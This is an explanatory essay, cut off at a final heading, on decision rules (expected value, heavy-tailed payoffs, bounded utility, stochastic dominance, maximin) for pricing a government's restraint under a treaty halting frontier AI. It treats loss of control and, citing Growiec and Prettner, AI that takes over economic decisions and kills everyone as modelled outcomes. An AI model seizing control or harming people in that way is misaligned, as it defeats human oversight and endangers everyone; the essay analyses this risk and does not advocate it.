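# Decision rules for governments when AI's possible gains and losses are both extreme

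## The choice a government faces and how expected value can fail

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop developing it by treaty, because they think people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. A government that joined such a treaty would give up any benefits the technology might have brought, and it could reasonably ask for compensation. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences of each option are uncertain, offers several rules for working out how much to ask for, and they lead to very different amounts.

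The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cost-benefit analysis and insurance both use this sum, and it works well for ordinary stakes. But if the possible gains and losses are both extreme enough, the sum is undefined, and so is any price for restraint that an analyst derives from it.

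### Develop or restrain

The government can either develop, which means pursuing frontier AI, or restrain, which means joining an agreement to forgo it. In return for restraint, it receives a transfer, T.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examine a real version of this choice, the treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the treaty, states would stop any work that materially advances towards superintelligence. If a government wrongly stays out and keeps developing AI, the result is human extinction. A government that halts development risks losing the technology's economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that refuse to sign or that cheat. Barrett and colleagues note that a government can revisit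 either decision, by withdrawing from the treaty or by signing it later. But it can sign later only if nothing has gone wrong by then, and the argument for the treaty includes the claim that the first lethal failure is final.

A small table shows these possibilities. Each row is a state of the world, one complete way things could turn out that doesn't depend on what the government chooses. Each entry is a payoff, a number for how good the result is for the government. The payoffs are invented and in arbitrary units.

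| State of the world | Develop | Restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | −100 | 0 + T |
| Ordinary technology | +5 | 0 + T |
| Windfall | +300 | 0 + T |
| Breakout | −10 | −40 + T |

A payoff of zero represents life without frontier AI. In the loss-of-control state, developers lose control of the technology if they build it. In the ordinary-technology state, it is useful but little more, and in the windfall state, it transforms medicine, science and incomes. In the breakout state, a rival breaches the agreement by developing frontier AI, secretly or openly. A government that has kept developing then loses 10 from the rivalry, while one that has restrained loses 40 because it faces the rival without the technology. The transfer is measured in the same units as the payoffs and is made in every state, including breakout.

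Sufficient compensation is the transfer at which a government following a given rule is indifferent between restraint and no restraint. It prefers restraint if the transfer is any larger. The figure can be negative, meaning the government would itself pay for the agreement.

The principle of dominance narrows the range of sufficient compensation before a government chooses a decision rule. An option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a near-consensus among researchers that a decision-maker should discard dominated options. Without a transfer, neither option in the table dominates, because developing does better in three states and far worse in the fourth. With a transfer of 300, restraint matches development in the windfall state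 and beats it in the other three. With a transfer of −100, development matches restraint under loss of control and beats it in the other three. So for any government that respects dominance, sufficient compensation lies in the range from −100 to 300.

That very wide bracket depends on which states the analyst lists. Without the windfall row, the upper end drops from 300 to 30, the gap between the two options under breakout. Dominitz and Manski point out that the action a rule picks can vary markedly with the set of states, and that abstract decision theory has treated that set as subjective. They also don't think any single rule is the right one for choosing inside the bracket, because the best action differs from state to state and there are at most reasonable ways to proceed.

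### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

Suppose first that everyone accepts a probability for each state. Expected value then gives sufficient compensation directly. It is the average gap between developing and restraining, with each gap weighted by the probability of its state:

sufficient compensation = −100 × P(loss of control) + 5 × P(ordinary technology) + 300 × P(windfall) + 30 × P(breakout)

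The formula also shows how much disagreement about the probabilities changes the price. Moving one percentage point of probability from ordinary technology to windfall raises the price by 2.95 units, while moving it from ordinary technology to loss of control lowers the price by 1.05. Two finance ministries that differ by ten points on the chance of a windfall will differ by almost 30 units on the price, and a ten-point disagreement is easy to imagine for a technology that does not exist yet.

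Often the parties will have no agreed probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American policy research institute RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. In the choice between developing and restraining AI, the uncertainty is mainly about the models and the probabilities. Dominitz and Manski use "deep uncertainty", "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" (after the economist Frank Knight) as synonyms for a situation in which the decision-maker can list the possible states but puts no probability distribution on them.

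Frontier AI seems to fit the label. Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how far anyone can test claims about them. Licensing authorities regularly approve dangerous systems that nobody has yet built, such as a new design of a familiar kind, because they can draw on predecessors, tests of components and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues class superintelligence as unprecedented in kind, which means that nobody can check either the answer or the argument against experience, and reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. People still offer probabilities for such systems, and those numbers are not necessarily worthless, but two careful people could reasonably arrive at different ones.

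A government under deep uncertainty lacks agreed probabilities. The failure of expected value itself is a separate problem, which can arise even when everyone knows every probability exactly, because of the size of the extreme gains and losses.

### Heavy tails

The table gives a single value to a windfall (+300) and to loss of control (−100), but each row covers a range of outcomes, from the large to the almost unimaginable. The average depends on how fast the probability falls as outcomes become more extreme.

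In a power-law distribution, the chance of an outcome larger than x falls roughly as 1/x^α, where α is the tail parameter. If α is 2, an outcome ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. When such a distribution starts at 1, outcomes between 1 and 10 add 1.8 to its average, those between 10 and 100 add 0.18, those between 100 and 1,000 add 0.018, and the total settles at 2. If α is 1 instead, an outcome ten times as large is only ten times as rare. Every tenfold band then adds the same amount, about 2.3, and since there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states that the mean of the standard power law, the Pareto distribution, is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Here, a distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.

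Dividing by a quantity that might be close to zero is enough to produce such tails. If 1 is divided by a number picked at random between 0 and 1, the result exceeds 1,000 whenever the number is below one thousandth. More generally, the chance that the result exceeds any value x above 1 is 1/x, which makes its mean infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a model with this structure for the waiting time until an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It proves that uncertainty about one growth parameter makes the expected wait infinite even if the explosion is certain to come. Although this result concerns a waiting time rather than a payoff, the same mechanism applies to any quantity that depends on a poorly known rate.

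Both losses and gains can have heavy tails. In the studies that Chen and Wang collect, tail parameters are between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents and cyber incidents, and below 1 for pandemic casualties and the financial returns from some technological innovations. These findings are not evidence about AI in particular, and whether AI's prospects have such tails is a separate dispute.

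Past data are of limited help in settling the matter, because rare events determine the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution and a sample will usually not contain them. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), for some power laws of the "80/20" kind, 92 per cent of observations fall below the true mean. A government could see only moderate effects from a technology for decades and still learn little about its average effect.

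If only the gains had such a heavy tail, expected value would still give an answer, though an unwelcome one. Developing would be worth plus infinity, and no finite transfer could compensate for giving it up. If only the losses had one, then under the same rule the government should accept any finite price for the agreement, however ruinous. When both have heavy tails, the expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, and the rule gives no answer because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

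### Two prospects without an expected value

The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its density at a value v is 1/(π(1 + v²)). The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson goes through the calculation in *The unexpected value of the future*. The positive half of the curve contributes plus infinity to the average and the negative half minus infinity, so the average is undefined.

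The Cauchy distribution has no well-defined expected value, even though its curve is symmetric around zero. Adding up the two sides in step, from −10 to 10, then from −100 to 100, and so on, gives zero. Going out twice as far on the right as on the left, from −10 to 20 and then from −100 to 200, also covers the whole curve, but the result approaches about 0.22. Repeated trials don't resolve the ambiguity, because the average of a million draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw.

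A coin-tossing game makes the same trouble visible in ordinary arithmetic. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, call it the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, on toss number n. If n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n; if n is even, the player pays 2ⁿ/n. The possible results are therefore +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series

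1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in that order, the terms approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but that order is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows that the same terms approach half that total, about 0.35, if each positive term is followed by two negative ones. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann's, the terms can be reordered to produce any total, including plus or minus infinity. This is possible because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity, so there are always enough left of either kind to move the running total up or down as needed. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. The game's apparent value changes even though the payoffs and their probabilities are the same.

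Such games matter even when they are very unlikely, because a millionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. If a government thinks there is one chance in a million that developing AI resembles the Pasadena game and is certain that it otherwise resembles the table, the expected value of developing is undefined. Philosophers call this contagion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, in which a person choosing between pizza and Chinese food cannot compare their expected values if each has even the tiniest chance of leading to a Pasadena game.

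Wilkinson takes one reply to this seriously. It may be overconfident to give zero probability to the future being better, or worse, than some stated amount, but the claim that one must also give some probability to every conceivable shape of distribution is stronger and less plausible. A government may perhaps give the Pasadena game zero probability, even though someone has thought of it. Wilkinson therefore puts more weight on a specific model of the far future that has heavy tails on both sides. How serious the problem is in practice depends on whether models like that deserve any credence.

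### How cut-offs decide the answer

In practice, analysts avoid infinities by choosing cut-offs, the largest gain and the largest loss they will count, and calculating a finite average. A short derivation shows the effect of using cut-offs.

Let the value of developing be v. Suppose that beyond a size of 1, gains have the density c/v², and losses of the same size have the same density. Each tail then carries a total probability of c. Now count gains only up to B and losses only up to A. The gains contribute

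∫ v × (c/v²) dv from 1 to B = c × ∫ (1/v) dv from 1 to B = c·ln(B)

where ln is the natural logarithm. By the same steps the losses contribute −c·ln(A). Together the tails add

c·ln(B) − c·ln(A) = c·ln(B/A)

to the mean. The two limits enter only through their ratio. With c = 0.1, so that each tail has a probability of 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Gains counted up to (B) | Losses counted up to (A) | B/A | Tails' contribution to the mean |
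|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | +0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1/10 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.69 |

The technology is the same in every row. Two analysts who agree on every probability can disagree about whether the extremes count for or against development, only because one uses a lower cut-off for losses. The result is the same whether they ignore outcomes beyond the cut-off or score them as if they were exactly at it, because scoring them adds c for gains and subtracts c for losses.

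The usual check for stability can also mislead. If an analyst raises both cut-offs tenfold, the result stays exactly the same because the ratio between them hasn't changed. An analyst who always sets the cut-off for gains ten times as high as the one for losses will get 0.23 every time, and one who sets them equal will get 0 every time, so both results will look robust.

Because logarithms grow slowly, a tenfold disagreement about the ratio of the cut-offs moves the result by only 0.23, measured in units of the size at which the tails begin. This can still matter in practice. If the tails begin at 100 on the payoff table's scale, the size of the loss it assigns to loss of control, then 0.23 becomes 23 table units, and the second and third rows above are 46 units apart. Heavier tails make the result much more sensitive to the cut-offs. With a tail parameter of 0.65, in the middle of the range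 for nuclear accidents, and a density of 0.1/v^1.65 on each side, cutting off gains at 10,000 and losses at 1,000 gives a contribution of about 4.0 instead of 0.23. Raising both cut-offs tenfold takes it to about 8.9, so the result then depends on their absolute size as well as their ratio.

Making gains more likely than losses does not solve the problem. Wilkinson finds that the expected values of such lopsided distributions are also undefined. In the derivation above, doubling the density of the gains changes the contribution to 0.2·ln(B) − 0.1·ln(A). With equal cut-offs, the result is positive but grows without limit as the cut-offs rise. With gains cut off at 1,000 and losses at a million, it is zero.

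Modelers commonly put bounds on such a model, but Chen and Wang warn that this can produce varying or even misleading results. A cut-off chosen for a good reason, such as a physical limit on how much there is to gain or lose, would be different because it would reflect a fact about the situation.

### What happens to the price of restraint

Under expected value, sufficient compensation is the expected value of developing minus the expected value of restraining without a transfer. If the expected value of developing is undefined, so is the difference, and nobody can show that a transfer of 10 is too little or that a transfer of 10 million is enough. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, counts among the theory's standard difficulties that a prospect with an undefined expectation cannot be compared with any guaranteed finite payoff, which is more or less what a compensated government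 receives.

Expected value can fail to rank two options even when one is plainly better. Nover and Hájek's Altadena game adds one dollar to every payoff of the Pasadena game, so it pays a dollar more however the coin falls. Yet neither game has an expected value, so expected value cannot rank them. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) shows that several proposed extensions of the theory also fail in cases where the right ranking seems obvious. A government therefore cannot use expected value alone to establish even that developing with a bonus of T is better than developing without one.

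The axioms behind the theory exclude very few valuations. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a result of Terrence Fine's that any finite valuations of the Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with the standard axioms, even valuations that put Pasadena above Altadena. Hájek and Nover regard this as a reason to look for better axioms. Until someone supplies them, a government could value such a prospect at either 5 or 5,000 without violating the axioms.

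Dominance can still be used, because it needs no averages, and it ranks Altadena above Pasadena as before. But it no longer limits the price of restraint to between −100 and 300, because those bounds came from the largest loss and the largest gain in the table. If gains have no upper limit, no transfer is large enough for restraint to dominate. If losses have no limit, no payment for the agreement is large enough for development to dominate. When both are unlimited, dominance doesn't rule out any finite price.

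A government in this position can try to mend expected value or choose by some other rule. There are five main responses, and each leads to its own price:

- Repair expected value, by limiting the payoffs or probabilities that count or by extending the theory to prospects that lack an expectation.
- Use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.
- Use minimax regret, where regret is an option's shortfall from the best option available in a given state, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
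- Use robust decision-making, a procedure in which analysts test options across many simulated futures, find where they fail and revise them.
- Satisfice, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one.

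## The case for keeping expected value

Expected value breaks down only when the extremes are heavy enough on both sides, so a government might reasonably try to mend the rule before giving it up. The rule uses whatever the parties know about how likely each outcome is, and it gives them one price that moves when the evidence does. Suppose they agree that loss of control has a probability of 10 per cent, ordinary technology 60, the windfall 10 and breakout 20. Then

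sufficient compensation = −100 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.2 = 29

If the windfall is worth 1,000 instead of 300, the price rises to 99. Each further 100 in the windfall adds 10 to the price, so the price has no upper limit if the windfall has none.

Tarsney describes two standard arguments for the rule. The first is that over a long enough series of independent gambles, maximising expected value will almost certainly do better than following any other rule. Most philosophers think this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an infinite series of choices, and a government may decide about frontier AI only once. The second relies on theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They show that a person whose preferences between risky options meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each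 outcome. Utility need not be proportional to money or lives, so a government can meet every condition and still give each further unit of gain less weight than the one before.

### Bounded utility

That freedom allows the first repair. Economists often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ln(c) if γ is 1

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. "Constant relative" means people are equally willing to gamble a given share of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2, the function is −1/c, so doubling consumption adds as much utility as going from the doubled level to infinity.

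A utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ is bounded on at most one side. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If γ is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling. Log utility (γ = 1) has neither, but its expected value can still be finite when consumption follows a power law. For a Pareto distribution of consumption that starts at 1, the average of ln(c) is 1/α, which is finite for every positive tail parameter α. Expected log utility may not be finite if the logarithm of consumption itself has heavy tails, as it might when nobody knows the growth rate.

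We can see the effect on the price of restraint by treating the payoffs and the transfer as changes to a starting income of 200, with the same probabilities.

| Risk aversion | Price, windfall 300 | Price, windfall 1,000 | Price, unlimited windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 99 | No finite amount |
| γ = 1 | 14 | 33 | No finite amount |
| γ = 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| γ = 3 | −8 | −7 | −6 |

With γ = 2, even an unlimited windfall raises the price only to about 10. Losses are still a problem, because there is no limit to how far they can lower utility. If loss of control left the government with an income of 1 instead of 100, a risk-neutral government would still ask for 19 to restrain itself, while one with γ = 2 would pay about 158 of its 200 for the agreement. Martin Weitzman's theorem about catastrophes, discussed in a later section, concerns this unlimited loss of utility.

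Wilkinson describes a kind of function that flattens out for large losses as well as large gains, which thins both tails. One example takes the square root of a payoff's size and keeps its sign. This doubles the tail parameter, so a tail with α = 1 gets a finite mean, and the price in the original table becomes about 10. But it also makes the government seek risk when it faces losses, so that it would prefer an even chance of losing 200 to a certain loss of 100, which is a strange attitude to catastrophe. Wilkinson also objects that people normally settle their attitude to risk by thinking about simple cases, whereas here they would be choosing one because it gives an answer in the hard cases.

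### How much extinction risk the gains are worth

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, applies constant relative risk aversion to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simpler of two models, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer. Once it reaches ten (10 per cent growth divided by 1 per cent risk), more growth is no longer worth the risk.

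Under log utility, reaching that point takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4 per cent. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases.

The second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 per cent a year instead of 2. Jones also considers a singularity, here meaning that consumption immediately becomes infinite. In another version, AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking in each case.

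| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) sums up the risk worth taking at γ = 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but the paper's figures are that low only at γ = 3. Infinite consumption adds little at these values because people are already close to the most utility that consumption can give them. Longer lives add a great deal because they are in the same units as the risk, since a person who avoids dying of cancer gains what a person killed by AI loses. The gains from longer lives become much larger if society gives the future more weight. In the singularity case with γ = 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1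 per cent if AI does not change mortality, but raises it to 91 per cent if AI halves mortality.

At each of these thresholds, a government would accept restraint without compensation. If it thought the risk was lower, it would want payment to restrain, and if it thought the risk was higher, it would pay for the agreement. Jones's calibration can also be used to calculate the payment. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1 and death counts as zero. Ignoring ordinary growth, suppose AI brings unlimited consumption with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Developing AI then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. Restraint is worth the same if a transfer permanently raises consumption to about 2.9 times today's level. This payment is very large but finite, and it falls to zero when the risk reaches one in seven.

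The loss is finite only because the model treats extinction as the worst possible outcome and gives it a fixed value. It leaves out a future of lasting misery, which some people would consider worse. Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024).

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over economic decisions and kills everyone at once if its goals conflict with human welfare. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) If all goes well, the economy grows by up to 40 per cent a year, against 1.75 per cent without the takeover. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the largest acceptable risk depends on risk aversion as follows:

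- At 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.
- At 1, the limit is about 45 per cent.
- At 1.5, it is 0.28 per cent.
- At 2, it is about 0.001 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison between welfare with and without AI as "not defined" when risk aversion is 0.7 and the discount rate is 0.2 per cent, because total welfare is infinite either way. In this case expected utility can't rank the two options, which is a problem expected value also has.

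At risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit for 10 per cent growth is about 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the gap comes from where each study sets zero utility. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. Growiec and Prettner set it at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a plausible multiple of subsistence. On that scale, people with risk aversion of 2 already have 99.998 per cent of the maximum possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's limits are therefore the better guide to how large the limit should be.

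In both studies, the acceptable risk falls sharply as risk aversion rises above 1, and this is the main objection to the repair. An official who moves from log utility to γ = 2 cuts the acceptable risk from about a third to about a twentieth without learning anything new about AI. Some evidence supports the higher figure, since Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates from people's own choices are above 1. But they also warn that the function uses one number for both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody has shown that the two are linked. Jones finds it unappealing that, when γ is 1 or less, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain annihilation. That is a fair reaction, but a government that rejects a utility function for this reason has partly decided how much risk to accept before doing the calculation.

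### Extending the theory

The second repair keeps every unit of gain and loss at full value and adds rules for comparing prospects that have no expected value. To test three such rules on one comparison, suppose that restraint yields exactly T, while the outcome of developing follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 29. The midpoint of that distribution matches the figure from the table, but its expected value is undefined.

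The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options by matching their outcomes by rank, the worst with the worst, the median with the median and the best with the best, and averaging the gaps. It can compare developing with a bonus to developing without one, which ordinary expected value cannot, because the gap at every rank is the bonus. But it cannot put a price on restraint here. When one option is a fixed payment, the average gap is the other option's expected value minus that payment, and that expected value is undefined. The theory would give an answer if restraint left the government exposed to the same extremes, perhaps because other countries go ahead anyway. If restraint without a transfer had a distribution of the same shape centred on 0, the gap at every rank would be 29, and so would the price.

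Kenny Easwaran proposed weak expectation theory, which *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) adopts and builds on. A prospect has a weak expectation of v if its average result over enough independent plays is almost certain to be as close to v as anyone likes. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69, which singles out the total from adding its terms in their original order. A player who repeatedly pays a little more than that to play will almost certainly end up losing money.

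A weak expectation exists only if the chance of a result larger than x in size, multiplied by x, shrinks towards zero as x grows. For the Cauchy distribution this product approaches 0.64 instead, so the theory cannot assign a value to restraint. Even where it can, its appeal depends on the same long run of repeated choices that a government does not have.

Invariant value theory does give a figure for sufficient compensation. It cuts an equal share of probability from each end of the distribution, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as the share shrinks to zero. In the test case the two sides balance, and the figure is 29. Wilkinson argues that real prospects lack expected values and offers this theory as a way to keep comparing them. Wilkinson also argues that cutting equal shares is not arbitrary, because no other way of cutting always values a symmetric prospect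 at its centre.

The result depends on exact symmetry. If the tail of gains has a density of 0.101/v² and the tail of losses 0.100/v², the average grows without limit as the cuts shrink, and no transfer is enough. If the tail of losses is the denser one, the government should accept any finite price for the agreement. Wilkinson accepts that a slight shift of probability towards the good extremes can outweigh any certain finite benefit, and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value will have this consequence. No evidence about AI could show that its two tails are equal to the third decimal place, so a government that used this theory could hardly ever rely on a finite price.

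Invariant value theory also violates independence, a common axiom of expected value. Independence requires that if developing is better than restraint, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Under the theory, a government's preference could change merely because it learned of some chance that events would settle the outcome whatever it chose. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps independence in these cases must give up some other very plausible condition.

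### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney suggests a rule that doesn't use averages, under which a person may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Unlike ordinary dominance, which compares options state by state, stochastic dominance compares only these chances.

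The principle decides little on its own. With the probabilities above, it raises the lowest possible price in the payoff table from −100 to −60 but leaves the highest at 300. In the Cauchy comparison it rules out no price, because developing always has some chance of exceeding T and some chance of falling below it.

Tarsney shows that the principle of rejecting stochastically dominated options rules out much more when people are also uncertain about things their choice doesn't affect. Someone who cares about the total value in the world has very little idea what that total is. A gain lifts the world to a given total only if the value of everything else falls short of it by no more than the gain, and a loss drops the world below that total only if everything else exceeds it by less than the loss. When the uncertainty about everything else is wide enough, the chances of these two cases are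 roughly proportional to the sizes of the gain and the loss. The option with the higher expected value can then have a better chance of reaching every total, which makes it stochastically dominant.

Tarsney considers a gamble that costs one life with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability p. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25. If the background value, which the choice doesn't affect, is 95 per cent certain to lie within 500 lives of its centre, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value would be positive when p is above 0.00025, but it would dominate only when p is above about 0.003. Stochastic dominance therefore nearly matches expected value for ordinary stakes, but leaves people freer to choose either option when the expected value depends on a small chance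 of a huge payoff.

The same thing happens with the transfer required for restraint. Suppose the payoff table has a background distribution of the same shape, with 95 per cent of its probability within about 3,000 units of its centre. Restraint then stochastically dominates if the transfer is above about 34, and development dominates if it is below about 25. If a 0.1 per cent chance of 30,000 replaces the 10 per cent chance of 300, and the other 9.9 percentage points go to ordinary technology, expected value hardly changes, to 29.5. But neither option now dominates for transfers between about zero and about 23,000.

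Tarsney's result is also difficult to apply to AI because it requires the background to be independent of the choice. A loss of control that killed everyone would destroy much of the value that the background is supposed to contain.

### Contested probabilities

All the finite prices from the payoff table assume that the parties agree on the probabilities. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of p(doom) that range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 per cent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton's is 50 per cent. If a government used LeCun's figure as the probability of loss of control, and adjusted the probability of ordinary technology to make up the difference, it would ask for about 39 in exchange for restraint. With Hinton's figure, it would pay 13 for the agreement.

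A defender of expected value can answer that a price that depends on probabilities at least gives the parties something to investigate, and that they may agree on more than they expect. If the other probabilities are again held fixed, sufficient compensation stays positive until the chance of loss of control reaches about 38 per cent. Governments that put that chance at 5 and 25 per cent would both want to be paid, with the first asking for 34 and the second for 13.

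## Maximin, which judges an option by its worst outcome

A government that cannot settle the chance of loss of control can leave probabilities out altogether. Under maximin, it finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. If W(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, the government picks the option that achieves

max over a of [ min over s of W(a, s) ]

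In the payoff table, the worst outcome of developing is −100, under loss of control. The worst outcome of restraint is −40 + T, under breakout. They are equal when

−40 + T = −100, so T = −60

Sufficient compensation is therefore −60. The government needs no payment to restrain, and would pay up to 60 for the agreement.

The windfall doesn't affect the calculation because it isn't the worst outcome of either option. If it were worth 3 million instead of 300, the result would still be −60. A heavy tail of gains also has no effect under maximin, even though it makes the expected value of developing infinite.

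By contrast, each unit of improvement in the worst outcome of restraint raises the price the government would pay for an agreement by one unit. Suppose allies promise help that cuts the loss from breakout from 40 to 10. The government would then pay up to 90 for the agreement. A transfer of 30 in every state would raise the price by the same amount, but the allies would have to pay it for certain, whereas they would have to provide the promised help only if a rival broke out. Money that stops when the agreement collapses is worth nothing under maximin, however large the sum, because the loss from breakout is still 40. A government using this rule should therefore bargain for protection against breakout before it bargains for money.

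This matters most for a country that does need compensation. A small state with a hostile neighbour might lose 150 if it restrained and breakout occurred. It would ask for a transfer of 50, but a guarantee covering 50 of the breakout loss would satisfy it equally well.

### From Wald to Rawls

Maximin comes from statistics. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, traces it to a 1950 book by the mathematician Abraham Wald, who wanted a way to choose between procedures for turning data into decisions. Wald worked with losses instead of payoffs, so he minimised the largest loss, which is equivalent to maximising the smallest payoff. He claimed only that the result was "reasonable" when the experimenter has no prior probabilities to work with.

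The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin a narrower justification in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they will have. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three features that Rawls thought made the rule sensible there:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
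- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls did not recommend maximin in general, and thought the case for it strongest when all three features are present to the highest degree.

### Precautionary principles for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to public policy in 2006. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds and little need for the extra $50 would be foolhardy to risk the bullet. Under Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle, governments should act against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

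Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has supported maximin more strongly at some times than at others. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* calls it appealing whenever probabilities are missing. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against worst cases partly for that reason, and partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and politicians put off immediate costs when the benefits come much later. By 2020, in *Maximin*, Sunstein thought the rule was generally a bad idea for regulation, though attractive in some conditions, including missing probabilities and fat tails. The 2024 article adds that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding that worst case does not sacrifice very large gains.

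A decision on frontier AI nearly meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein believes that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, but asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years. More data may not help much. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that the available evidence often fits several theories, and that researchers too often pick one and report its predictions with unwarranted certainty.

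Developing AI meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if loss of control means extinction. But the worst outcome of restraint must also be bearable, and it would not be if a state that holds back could suffer the same catastrophe.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A rich country might say that it cares little for more income. Jones's results support this view for consumption but not for longer lives, and a poor country could not say that it cares little even for more income.

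Sunstein discusses the objection that maximin is trivial. If a government can remove a catastrophic risk while giving up almost nothing, it hardly needs maximin to justify doing so. If it must give up a lot, Rawls's justification no longer applies, and the government needs some other reason to ignore the loss. Frontier AI looks like the second case, so maximin would need a better defence here than Rawls's.

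Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's argument transfers to policy. Rawls could stipulate one decision-maker, two well-defined options and a choice that nobody can revise. Climate policy has none of these, and measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own. A treaty on AI is perhaps better defined than a policy of "ambitious mitigation", but a government that signs it can still withdraw, and breakout is the kind of catastrophic risk that a precaution can create.

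### Softer versions of the rule

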